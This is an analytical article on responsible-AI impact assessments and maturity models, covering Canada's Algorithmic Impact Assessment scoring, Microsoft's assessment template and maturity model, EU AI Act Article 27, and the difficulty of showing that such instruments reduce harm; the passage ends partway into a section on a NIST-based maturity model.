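# Impact assessments and maturity models for responsible AI: what they measure and whether they change deployment

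## What these instruments are and what would count as success

Responsible AI usually means the work of finding and limiting the harm that AI systems do to people. Companies and public bodies use several standard instruments for this work. An impact assessment is a structured written examination of whom an AI system may affect, how, and what its owners will do about it. A human-AI interaction toolkit is a collection of guidelines, worksheets and design patterns for how an AI product sets expectations, handles errors and gives its users control. A maturity model is a scale of ordered levels on which an organisation grades its own practices, usually along several dimensions.

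All of these instruments produce documents. Researchers have far less evidence on whether they also change which systems organisations release, and whether fewer people come to harm as a result.

### One system under each instrument

Suppose a city welfare office receives 10,000 applications for benefits a month and has enough investigators to check 1,000 of them. The office wants a model, trained on past investigations, that scores every application for the likelihood of a false statement. Investigators would check the 1,000 applications with the highest scores, and the office would withhold payment until they finished. Many of those applicants will have told the truth, and they will wait weeks for money they need for rent.

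The team that builds the model would fill in the impact assessment. In Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022), for example, the team describes the purpose of the ranking, lists everyone with a stake in it (applicants, their children, investigators, perhaps landlords) and writes down possible benefits and harms for each. It must also define predictable failures, including false positives, and explain whom they would hurt. The model meets one of Microsoft's triggers for a "Sensitive Use" because it can affect someone's access to social welfare benefits. Near the end, the team lists the harms in a table with its first ideas for mitigations (measures to make a harm less likely or less severe). Reviewers sign off before development begins. The team then updates the form at least once a year, whenever it adds a new intended use, and before each new release stage. Microsoft's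 *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* marks the lists of stakeholders, harms and mitigations as work for the whole team.

An interaction toolkit covers a narrower subject, the investigator's screen and the applicant's letter. A designer would use it to decide whether the investigator sees only a rank or also the reasons for it, how an investigator dismisses a wrong flag, and whether an applicant can find out that the payment is on hold and ask a person to look again. Most of these choices belong to the design stage, though complaints after release may reopen them. Google's People + AI Guidebook is a well-known example. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 empirical studies, cites a 2023 study in which practitioners said the guidebook had revealed risks to customers that they had overlooked.

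A maturity model would assess the welfare office rather than the welfare model itself. *Responsible AI Maturity Model* (Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews and focus groups with 90 specialists and practitioners at Microsoft and elsewhere. It defines 24 dimensions, each with five levels, covering leadership and policy, how teams work together, and how they handle particular risks. The paper recommends that both senior leaders and team members grade every dimension and treat disagreement as a finding. For example, the director of the welfare office might rate its AI policy highly while the developers have never read it. Vorvoreanu and colleagues advise against adding the grades into an overall score or using them to punish anyone. A later paper on the same 24 dimensions, *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model* (2025), still describes the framework as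 "an initial step". Maturity assessments are not tied to a release date; the *RAI Maturity Model* from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, applies to all stages of a system's life. Some maturity models come closer to assessing individual systems. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024), for instance, grades an organisation's general arrangements separately from its system-level measures.

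### Where they came from

Impact assessment began in environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to examine how a proposed project would affect the environment. According to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021), the Act's drafters hoped that agencies would plan different projects once they had to show the public the effects. Privacy and data protection law later adopted impact assessments too.

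*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) extended impact assessment to automated decisions by public agencies. It proposed that an agency disclose a system before acquiring it, carry out its own assessment, take public comments, give outside researchers access and renew the assessment later. The paper contrasted this with the assessments that European data protection law requires, which organisations need not make public and which include no review by outside researchers. Canada's federal government soon adopted a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). The survey *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists impact assessment, documentation, audit and redress as the field's main means of making organisations answer for their systems before a journalist or researcher forces them to.

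Maturity models come from software engineering. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Capability Maturity Model, which the US Defense Department wanted for judging its software contractors. Responsible-AI maturity models keep the ascending levels but replace the software practices with ethical ones.

### From a completed form to less harm

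A form protects nobody by existing. For the assessment of the welfare model to reduce harm, five things have to happen in order:

1. Someone completes the assessment.
2. The assessors recognise a harm.
3. They choose a mitigation.
4. The office changes the system or stops it.
5. Fewer people suffer harm.

Suppose, as an arbitrary figure, that four in five assessments make it through each of the five steps. Only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) would end in less harm, even though the success rate at each step seems high.

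**Completion** can fail because nobody starts the form. The office may decide that its model is a sorting aid and not a decision system, or it may move the model into a lower risk category without altering it, which is called reclassification. Offices also acquire some systems in ways that nobody checks. According to Reisman and colleagues, the data analysis company Palantir supplied its platform to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made it less visible to the city council. Lack of time is probably a more common reason. More than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies often prioritize other AI development over responsible-AI work.

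**Recognition** of a harm depends on what the assessors count and what they know. Watkins and colleagues point out that the "impacts" on a form are proxies for harms and can diverge from what people experience. The welfare office might record an average delay of 19 days, which is easy to measure, and never learn that some applicants lost their homes. Deng and colleagues describe a study in which participants tried to remove bias by deleting or ignoring features such as sex. A welfare team that deletes nationality may think it has removed the bias, even though postcode and first language still give the model much of the same information. Some effects appear only once a system is in use, however well informed the team was.

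For **mitigation**, the team chooses among measures that vary widely in strength. It could propose that the office keep paying applicants during an investigation, which would remove most of the harm but cost money. It could instead write that investigators will receive training, and either answer would complete that part of the form.

**Change** requires someone with the power to order it. Watkins and colleagues point out that an assessment only supplies information for others to act on and does not itself mitigate harm. If the city has already signed with a vendor, a change may mean a fee and a late launch, and Deng and colleagues found many papers reporting that leaders resist responsible-AI work that costs money or causes delay. Deng and colleagues also warn of "symbolic compliance", in which an organisation adopts the documents and committees but carries on much as before. This is a good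 argument for doing the assessment before the contract is signed, as Reisman and colleagues proposed, when changes still cost little.

**Harm reduction** can fail even after a real change to the system. If the office removes postcode from the data, investigators will still take on 1,000 cases a month, so the delays may simply shift from one group of honest applicants to another. The office could detect this only by recording who waited and for how long.

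An interaction toolkit depends on much the same chain of steps, with a design review in place of the assessment. A maturity model is further removed from applicants, because a higher grade helps them only if the habits behind it lead staff to assess or design particular systems better.

The chain does not cover every way an assessment can succeed. A careful assessment of a sound system should change nothing, so the share of systems that teams alter does not measure success by itself. An assessment may also have an effect before anyone writes it, because an office that expects to publish one may decide against buying the model. Deng and colleagues similarly report that regulation often leads companies to create policies and roles before enforcement begins.

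### The missing comparison

Suppose the office completes its assessment, adjusts the model, and afterwards investigates fewer honest people. To credit the assessment, a researcher needs to know how many honest people the office would have investigated without it. Nobody can observe that number, so the researcher has to estimate it from a comparison.

In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) reserve *effectiveness* for this causal link between using a tool in a given setting and getting the desired outcome. They separate it from *usability*, meaning how easily people can use the tool, and from *efficacy*, meaning whether it can produce the outcome under ideal experimental conditions. Only four of the 37 publications they examined, which covered 27 responsible-AI tools, directly discussed claims about effectiveness. Most evaluations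 tested usability, often with small groups. Similarly, in the wider literature, 106 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues collected used interviews, and two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn why a form goes unread, but not what would have happened without it.

*Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening Evaluation Standards* (2025) explains that a simple before-and-after comparison of an AI deployment can be badly misleading. At the welfare office, for example, wrongful investigations had been falling by 50 a month for half a year, from 700 to 450, because employers were sending better wage data. In the six months after the assessment, they averaged 350 a month, down from 575 in the previous six. But if the earlier trend had continued, the average would have been 275, so the office did worse than it would have done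 anyway. Statisticians call this design an interrupted time series. It assumes that the earlier trend would have continued, but a fall of 50 a month cannot continue indefinitely.

Random allocation would be cleaner. For example, if forty cities planned to buy the same model, a lottery could decide which twenty must assess it. Few governments or companies would agree to this, and Berman and colleagues note that both the tools and the development work around them keep changing, which makes it hard to keep an experiment's conditions constant. They list substitutes from education and health research. One is difference-in-differences, which compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same period. Another is regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. This method seems well suited to a scored questionnaire with a threshold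 for extra duties, but it fails if staff can adjust their answers to get the system onto the side they prefer, because the systems on either side then differ in more than their scores.

This is an example of selection effects, which are differences between groups that come from who ended up in them and not from the instrument. They can make assessment look either worse or better than it is. If rules send the riskiest systems to assessment, assessed systems will do more harm than unassessed ones, and the assessment will look useless or even harmful. Voluntary assessment will look more effective than it is, because careful organisations are the ones that volunteer. Berman and colleagues raise the same problem about company size and culture, which may affect both whether a tool works and whether anyone had the staff to use it.

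Even a good comparison needs a count of harm, which usually doesn't exist. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that official bodies and incident databases disagree on what an AI incident is. If an investigator cancels a wrong flag an hour before the rent is due, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, could record a near harm, but the OECD's definition covers only harm that has happened. No widely adopted system collects near misses. Organisations can't detect some diffuse harms from the systems they run, so the people affected have to report them, but an applicant who waits five weeks for a payment may not know that a model was involved. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), which analyses 1,123 incidents from the database, therefore treats them as a sample of publicly visible failures, not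 a full count of harm. Counts can also mislead because an assessment that leads an office to monitor its model properly will raise the number of recorded harms, even if the real number falls.

Abandoned systems are the hardest to count. If the welfare office drops the model because of its assessment, the instrument has had the largest effect it could. But the city has no system to register, no incident to report and little reason to publish the form. A researcher who samples deployed systems will miss every such case and underestimate the effect of assessment by an unknown amount.

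### What each kind of evidence can test

Evidence about an early link in this chain can rule out a benefit through the chain, but it can't establish one. For example, if an audit of the paperwork finds that nobody completes the assessments, they can't help anyone this way. Full completion would leave the question of whether they reduce harm as open as before.

| Kind of evidence | Links it can test | Main gap |
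|---|---|---|
| Trials in which people assess a described system | Recognition, mitigation | Participants usually have no real system to change |
| Studies inside companies | Mitigation, change | They rest largely on staff accounts, with no comparison group |
| Surveys, including maturity surveys | Completion | Respondents describe their own organisations |
| Official audits and public registers | Completion; sometimes mitigation and change | They rarely measure harm |
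| A legal deadline for compliance | Completion, change | Agencies may reclassify systems instead of changing them |
| Single systems followed over time | Potentially all five | One case cannot show what would have happened otherwise |
| Records of similar instruments in other fields | Change, harm reduction | The result may not carry over to AI |

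## What impact assessment forms ask and how they score answers

Impact assessment forms differ most in how the answers are used. Some forms convert them into a score that determines the organisation's later duties, while others have a reviewer judge the written answers. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) is a good example of a scored form because the federal government publishes the scoring rule and departments publish their completed assessments.

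### How Canada calculates an impact level

Canadian federal departments must complete the AIA for systems that help make administrative decisions, meaning decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the requirement covers systems that only support an official who makes the final decision.

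The department answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a web page last updated in May 2026, lists the maximum score for each area:

| Area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
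| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The Government of Canada's *Modification du texte de l'outil d'évaluation de l'incidence algorithmique* (2025) gives the wording of the questions. Under "project", the department states whether it considered a process without automation, and whether users, journalists or auditors have already complained about the service. In the algorithm questions, it states whether anyone has checked if the model's inputs could stand in for protected characteristics, which was the postcode problem in the welfare example. Under "impact", the department estimates how long the effects of a decision will last and whether officials can reverse them. It also rates the effects on rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment,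 each on a four-step scale from "little or none" to "very high".

The points from the risk questions add up to a raw impact score. The department deducts 15% from this score if the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum (62 of 77 points), and nothing otherwise. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Scores up to 25% are Level I (little or no impact), those above 25% and up to 50% are Level II (moderate), those above 50% and up to 75% are Level III (high), and those above 75% are Level IV (very high).

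If the welfare model belonged to a Canadian federal department and had a raw score of 90, or 53% of the maximum, it would be at Level III. With 61 or fewer mitigation points, its score would not change. A 62nd point would cut the score by 15%, from 90 to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, and move the model to Level II.

Only systems near a boundary can change level in this way. A system with a raw score between 51% and about 59% can drop from Level III to Level II, and one with a score between 76% and about 88% can drop from Level IV to Level III. A system that scores above about 88% stays at Level IV however good its mitigations are.

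A more serious problem is that adding the areas together allows a system to get the maximum score for both decision and impact without reaching Level III. Those scores total 60 points, which is 36%, or Level II, if the system scores nothing elsewhere. A real system with such severe effects would almost certainly use personal data and so score some points elsewhere, but it would need about 26 of them to reach Level III. Mitigation points are also added together, so a department could score zero for consultations and still qualify for the deduction with 62 of the 67 points available for other measures.

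### What changes with the level

The level determines which duties apply. The table below lists the main ones from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | As Level III |
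| Explanation | General, published | Individual, when a client is refused a benefit or service | As Level II | As Level II |
| Final decision | A system may make it | A system may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

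At every level above the first, a department could also meet the review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lets the department choose the expert reviewers, who may work for another part of government or for a contractor.

For the welfare model, the 62nd mitigation point would remove the requirements for a person to make the final decision and for the deputy head's approval. In an earlier version of the AIA, keeping a log of when officials overrule the system earned one point. If it still does, that log could supply the 62nd point, and the department would no longer have to leave the final decision to a person.

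A deduction can be reasonable because a department that already controls its risks may need fewer controls imposed from outside. But the existing measures must address the same harm as the duty they replace. Good data security, for example, does not help an applicant whom the model has wrongly flagged.

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. The government's November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, would have required an assistant deputy minister to approve even Level I and II systems. It would also have required departments to record and act on complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, which they can only predict when they complete a questionnaire before launch.

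No score prohibits a system. A project with all 169 points would be at Level IV, and the Treasury Board could still approve it.

### Unknown answers

When a department does not know the answer to a question, it must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But it can understate the risk when the question is about risk, because an unknown risk gets the lowest score available.

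If the welfare team didn't know how long a delayed payment affects a family, it would choose the answer "brief", just as it would if it had followed up with fifty families and found that they all recovered within a week. Readers of the published form couldn't tell the two cases apart. The rule also gives the team little reason to find out how long the effects last, since it already has the lowest score and research could only raise it.

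Departments complete the AIA at the beginning of the design phase, when they know little, and again before the system goes into production, when gaps in their knowledge should affect the result less. They must also review it on a schedule after that. But a second assessment helps only with facts that somebody has learned in the meantime, and the team won't learn how long families suffer just by building the model.

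Scoring every unknown as the worst case would remove this advantage, but it would push many early projects into Levels III and IV, including plenty of harmless ones. Senior officials would then spend time on paperwork that the second assessment makes obsolete. It would be better to assign a provisional level and publish a list of unknowns that the department must resolve before launch. The 2025 questionnaire already does something similar for one question. A department that does not know what proportion of clients the system will process can select "unknown" but must explain why.

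### One completed form

Employment and Social Development Canada, which runs the country's unemployment insurance, built a model to reduce a backlog of old claims. When new information about a claim arrives, officers may have to recalculate the benefit. This had produced about 300,000 work items a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department planned to close the claims in the "no change" group and have officers concentrate on the rest.

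Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give the model a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. These appear to use the scale in an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had maximums of 126 and 46. On that scale, the mitigation score was too low to reduce the raw score, which stayed at 24% of the maximum. This put the model at Level I, which required no expert review, notice to claimants or special approval.

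Of the 30 points, 18 came from questions about data. The model received four points for connecting to other IT systems and one for its effect on claimants' economic interests, which the department rated as "little to no impact". Judging by the AIA's scores for similar answers elsewhere, a rating of "moderate" would have added only one point. This raises a question of construct validity, meaning whether a score measures what it is said to measure. Personal data and complicated IT connections create risks, but a score that depends on them this heavily is a weak indicator of whether people will lose money.

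The department also answered "no" when asked whether its clients were particularly vulnerable. Public Services and Procurement Canada answered "yes" to the same question, and received three points, in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an AI assistant that helps staff resolve federal employees' pay problems. Federal employees with pay problems may well be vulnerable, but people on unemployment insurance seem no less so. Three more points would have raised the unemployment model's score to 33, or 26%, and put it at Level II, where the department would have needed an expert review and a notice to claimants.

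The written explanations are weak. When asked why the effects on people's rights would be small, the department replied that the model would reduce the backlog and let officers prioritise important cases. It gave the same two sentences in answer to five other questions, including those on equality and how long the effects would last. These sentences explain why the department wanted the model but don't answer the questions.

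The department's answer on economic interests is much better. It reported that the model correctly identifies "no change" claims 90% of the time. It also recognised the main harm, naming as the worst case a claimant who is owed a higher benefit but whose claim the model marks as unchanged. To mitigate this, officers would check a random sample of the claims with no expected change, and would recalculate any claim if the claimant enquired. However, claimants would enquire only if they suspected a mistake. At Level I the department had to publish a general explanation of the model's role, but it did not have to post a notice in the channels that claimants use. The revised questionnaire at least asks directly how badly a mistake would affect someone whom the system wrongly includes or excludes.

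The pay assistant's form has different problems. The assistant scored 37 out of 46 for mitigation, just over 80%, which reduced its raw score from 54 to 46 but left it at Level II. The department rated the effect on health and well-being as "moderate" because the assistant would spare staff repetitive work and improve their job satisfaction, so an expected benefit increased the risk score. Several of the low ratings were based on the prototype's use of synthetic data, so they described the test rather than the planned use on real employees' pay.

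Two forms are too few to show how common such answers are, but Canadian officials acknowledge that quality varies. For *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (2024), Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, interviewed two officials who oversee the AIA. They thought the forms had improved since 2019. IT departments had often completed the early ones without enough knowledge of law or social effects. Departments that consult the officials' team tend to produce more robust assessments, but they aren't required to consult it.

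### Forms without a score

Microsoft's template has ordered categories but no points. For each intended use, the team chooses among five descriptions of how ready the technology is, three of how complex the task is, and five of what people will do, which range from only responding to system alerts to having to approve every output. The team also lists uses that the system does not support and considers how someone could misuse the system. It then marks which of 17 goals from the company's Responsible AI Standard apply, and must meet the requirements for those goals.

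Microsoft's template avoids adding unlike risks together. It has three triggers for a Sensitive Use: an effect on someone's legal position or life opportunities, a risk of physical or psychological injury, and a threat to human rights. Any one trigger is enough, so simple technology and tidy data can't offset it. The company's standard requires the team to report a Sensitive Use to its Office of Responsible AI, but this depends on the team recognising it.

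At sign-off, each reviewer confirms that the document benefited from collaborative work and different kinds of expertise, and at least the product manager checks that it is complete. Reviewers can add comments and withhold approval, but neither they nor the product manager have to state that the remaining harms are acceptable.

The template has no publication step, but public bodies that use it may have to disclose the result. Callaghan Innovation, New Zealand's innovation agency, completed the *Microsoft Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* for a public pilot called GovGPT, and the completed form appeared on a website for official information requests. On the form, the agency recorded that spoken output would be in English, with fluent spoken Māori possible in the future.

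Article 27 of the EU AI Act makes an assessment of fundamental rights a legal duty for some organisations that use high-risk AI. It covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first use, the organisation must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system, and for how long and how often
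- the groups of people whom the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

A European welfare office would probably have to carry out such an assessment for the model in the example. The EU's 2026 amendments moved the start date for this duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of its results.

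The international standard ISO/IEC 42005:2025 advises organisations on how to carry out impact assessments. It covers the system, its data and models, the environment in which it will operate, the people it affects, and the foreseeable benefits and harms. It also recommends that organisations set their own thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. It is guidance, so it contains no requirements that an auditor could certify. ISO/IEC 42001, a related standard for AI management systems, does require an impact assessment.

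The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a method called HUDERIA in 2024. Work on it dates back at least to the Council's provisional draft, *Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law Impact Assessment of AI systems* (2021). Assessors first examine the system's context, including whether AI is a suitable solution at all. They then consult the people affected, estimate the risks and write a mitigation plan. They judge each harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and likelihood. Unlike the AIA, HUDERIA does not add these judgements to points for IT connections or data sources.

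| Instrument | Who completes and approves it | Publication | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's AIA | The department, with higher approval at Levels III and IV | Required before production | Approvers can refuse, but no score forbids release |
| Microsoft template | The product team and its named reviewers | No requirement | Reviewers can withhold approval before development |
| Article 27 | The organisation using the system; no specified signatory | Results go to a regulator; public authorities register a summary | Must precede first use, but needs no approval from the regulator |
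| ISO/IEC 42005 | Whomever the organisation chooses | The organisation decides | Only what the organisation's own rules provide |
| HUDERIA | Whomever the government or organisation chooses | No binding requirement | None of its own |

An organisation that submits an honest account of serious risks has met its duty under Article 27 to assess them, whatever it does next. The regulator can still use its other powers to act against a dangerous system.

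### What the forms have in common

For *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence Impact Assessments* (2023), Stahl and colleagues examined 181 documents and found 38 actual impact assessments. They compared the assessments' purpose, scope, timing, methods and transparency, and found some but not full agreement on content, structure and implementation. They consider the assessments most useful for stimulating reflection and discussion. This aim is more modest than measuring risk, and it suits a form with open questions better than one whose score determines legal duties.

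Newer government forms also share much of their content but arrange it differently. The first part of the Government of the Netherlands' *AI Impact Assessment* (2023) covers the system's purpose and expected effects, and the second covers its design and use. This separates the decision whether to use AI from decisions about how to build it, though according to the form, assessors often need technical details from the second part to complete the first. The Australian Government's *Guidance for the AI impact assessment tool* (2025) includes a table to help staff judge how serious the consequences of a risk would be. A shared table like this might have helped the two Canadian departments answer more consistently.

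The most important omission is a condition for stopping. Canada's AIA, Microsoft's template and Article 27 all require assessors to identify harms, but none sets a level of harm at which the organisation must abandon the system. Microsoft's list of restricted uses comes closest. A universal limit would be hard to write, since an error rate that is tolerable in a film recommendation could be disastrous in a benefits system, but an organisation could set its own limit for each system before testing begins. For example, the welfare office might decide to drop the model if more than 5% of the people it flags are found to be honest and missed a rent payment because of the delay.

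### Whether "impacts" measure harm

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue that these difficulties come from more than poor drafting. They studied the history of impact assessment in other fields and concluded that an "impact" is a construct, meaning that an institution decides which harms to count, how to describe them and who must respond.

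The unemployment insurance assessment favoured information that was easy to collect. The department could easily count the IT systems the model connected to. It would have had to ask claimants to find out how a missed benefit increase affected them, but it recorded no consultation outside the federal government.

Metcalf and colleagues add that the people affected need a say in what counts as an impact. An organisation could therefore improve every question on its form and still not meet this requirement, if it alone chose the questions, answered them and judged the answers.

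Any usable form has to simplify, because no department can record every way a delayed payment might affect thousands of households. Simple categories also let a central office treat different departments alike. Without a common scale, each department could argue that its own system deserved the lightest requirements. Dawn Hall, one of the officials Kaye interviewed, defended the AIA's score as a way to match the strictness of the requirements to the level of risk.

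This reply is right about the need to simplify. Metcalf and colleagues accept some distance between impacts and actual harms when they recommend that the two be as close as possible. But the need for simplicity doesn't justify the AIA's particular simplifications. It would be just as simple to let one very high impact rating set a minimum level, or to stop treating ignorance as low risk. Microsoft's triggers already work much like the first change, and they make its form no harder to complete.

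Kaye also warns that people may misinterpret scores, especially when the guidance is poor. A figure such as 24% is a sum of weights that officials chose by judging how important each question was relative to the others, though it can look like a measurement of danger. To test those weights, researchers would have to compare the scores with what happened to people after deployment. They might find that the 18 data points in the unemployment assessment predict harm well. Until someone makes that comparison, the level is best read as an administrative decision about how much scrutiny a system will get.

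## What maturity models score and whether scores track incidents

Unlike a level on Canada's AIA, a maturity grade usually has no automatic consequences, because the organisation grades itself and decides what to improve. The grades could still be useful if organisations with higher ones did less harm. Testing this requires grades that reflect how people actually work and a count of harms that doesn't depend on how mature the organisation is, and existing studies have trouble with both.

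### The 24 dimensions in Microsoft's model

Vorvoreanu and colleagues divide the 24 dimensions of their model into three groups. Five are organisational foundations, such as leadership, policy and tools, which senior managers largely control. Ten describe how teams approach the work, including how early they start and whether engineers and designers understand each other. The other nine cover practice, including how teams identify, measure, mitigate and monitor risks. The groups form a pyramid because good practice depends on good teamwork and both depend on the foundations.

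The table below summarises the five levels for the monitoring of risks after release, with invented examples from the welfare office.

| Level | What teams do | At the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Latent | They don't actively monitor the system and may not read reports from outside | A complaint about a withheld payment sits in a general inbox |
| 2. Emerging | They sometimes look into a complaint, but mainly track technical performance | Staff investigate a few complaints and measure how fast the model returns its scores |
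| 3. Developing | They review user reports systematically and begin to check for some harms | Staff read every complaint and ask whether investigators trust the ranking too much |
| 4. Realizing | They set measurable goals for specific risks, look for unforeseen failures and test continuously | Staff compare wrongful flags across groups of applicants every month |
| 5. Leading | They also plan their response to failures in advance and can quickly add new measures | Staff switch the model off if wrongful flags pass a limit they set before launch |

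An organisation must meet all the criteria for one level before it moves to the next. At Level 5 here, the team decides beforehand how it will respond to failures, for instance by shutting down part of the system. This comes close to the stopping condition that the impact assessment forms lack.

A few other dimensions also describe deployment outcomes. Under "motivation for AI products", a Level 2 team that finds a problem puts off the solution indefinitely or until a later release. A Level 3 team delays the release to deal with at least the major problems, and a Level 4 team may decide not to build the product at all. These criteria are the most relevant to whether responsible-AI work changes what organisations release. But teams grade themselves on them through discussion, without having to list the releases they delayed or cancelled. Such a list would take little effort to keep and would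 be better evidence than the grade.

To build the model, Vorvoreanu and colleagues interviewed 47 people about how practices differed and which versions seemed more mature. They then refined the dimensions and wrote the levels with 56 experts inside Microsoft, through 23 focus groups and 17 more interviews. The levels therefore describe what experienced specialists consider good practice. This is a sensible start, but specialists can agree on a practice that does little for the people affected.

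Some criteria are also only loosely connected with harm. To reach Level 5 for policy, an organisation needs rules so advanced that they influence outside laws or standards. A welfare office with an excellent policy that had no such influence would stay at Level 4. Two of the 24 dimensions concern user-experience specialists, and the model comes from a user-experience research team. Those specialists may well matter this much, but a team of lawyers or statisticians would probably have chosen different dimensions.

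Vorvoreanu and colleagues give good reasons for their advice against an overall score. Some dimensions matter more than others, so Level 5 for tools is worth less than Level 5 for leadership. Dimensions also depend on each other, and a low grade in one may hold back another. Their advice against punishment is practical too, because staff at the welfare office would have a strong reason to report a Level 4 if their director would lose funding over a Level 2.

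They also warn that Level 5 may not suit every organisation, and consider studying the higher levels more useful than determining an organisation's current level. Vorvoreanu and colleagues now recommend a planning workshop in which people from different business units choose a few dimensions to work on for, say, six months. The participants set a target level for each dimension and list the actions needed to reach it. This use of the model is closer to planning than to measurement.

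The 2025 conference paper *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model* adds findings on why organisations struggle, stressing that the dimensions depend on each other, mature work requires several kinds of collaboration, and teams need to begin early in development. Because these findings come from experts' accounts, they strengthen the case that the model covers what specialists care about, but they can't show that an organisation at Level 4 does less harm than one at Level 2.

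### A survey of 1,000 organisations

Researchers at Stanford University and the consulting firm Accenture, led by Anka Reuel, applied a maturity model much more widely in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, surveying 1,000 organisations in February and March 2024. The abstract gives the coverage as 20 industries and 19 regions, while the methods section gives 19 industries and 20 countries.

The respondents were senior executives, or managers who reported to them, at organisations with global revenue of at least $500 million. All had some knowledge of responsible-AI decisions. The researchers excluded organisations that neither named a relevant AI risk nor expected AI regulation within five years. That group probably includes some of the least mature organisations, so the average scores may be higher than they would be for large companies in general.

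Each organisation received two scores out of 100. The organisational score covered arrangements such as governance, risk management, training and support from leaders. For each arrangement, the respondent chose the best-fitting of five descriptions, worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. The operational score covered specific measures in AI systems, such as testing performance across demographic groups. A measure earned 100 points if the organisation required it for all relevant systems, and 0 otherwise. The researchers averaged the points in each part and converted the averages into levels.

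| Level | Score | Organisational maturity | Operational maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0–12.5 | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Assessing | 12.5–37.5 | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Determined | 37.5–62.5 | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| Managed | 62.5–87.5 | 63.4% | 6.0% |
| Optimized | 87.5–100 | 8.9% | 0.8% |

About 72% of organisations reached one of the top two levels for organisational maturity, but only 7% did for operational maturity. None reached the top level in both. The paper interprets this as a gap between planning and execution, and warns that organisations may look better prepared than they are.

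The warning is reasonable, but the scoring exaggerates the gap between organisational and operational scores. An organisation that is still introducing a central monitoring plan gets 50 organisational points, while one that is still introducing a fairness test gets no operational points, even if half its systems have passed the test. The researchers could check how much this matters by giving partial credit for partly introduced operational measures. Some gap would probably remain, since 7% of respondents did not have a single measure fully in place.

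More seriously, the operational score can reward an organisation for overlooking risks. The questionnaire asked only about measures for risks that the respondent had already called relevant. Suppose a bank recognises only reliability risks and has five of the six reliability measures on the list. It scores 83, which puts it at the Managed level. A second bank has the same five measures but also recognises fairness risks, for which it has one of five measures. It has six of 11 measures, so it scores 55 and drops to Determined, although it has every measure the first bank has and one more. Canada's AIA has a similar weakness when it gives unknown risks the lowest score.

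In the survey, an organisation's operational score was about 0.65 points lower for each additional type of risk it recognised. The paper suggests that many risks at once may strain an organisation's resources, but the scoring rule alone could produce the same pattern.

The questionnaire asked whether organisations track and report incidents, but not how many they had, so the survey can't test whether either score is associated with less harm. Accenture paid for the collaboration and employed four of the paper's seven authors. As a consulting firm, it benefits from the conclusion that most large companies still have work to do. The researchers did publish the questions and the scoring rule, so readers can find the problems described above for themselves.

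### A model based on NIST's framework

In *Evolving AI Risk Management*, Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) took their criteria from the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), instead of asking specialists for new ones. The framework is a voluntary set of recommended practices in four parts. Organisations "map" their risks by learning what could go wrong, "measure" them, "manage" them by putting mitigations in place, and "govern" the work through policies and assigned roles.

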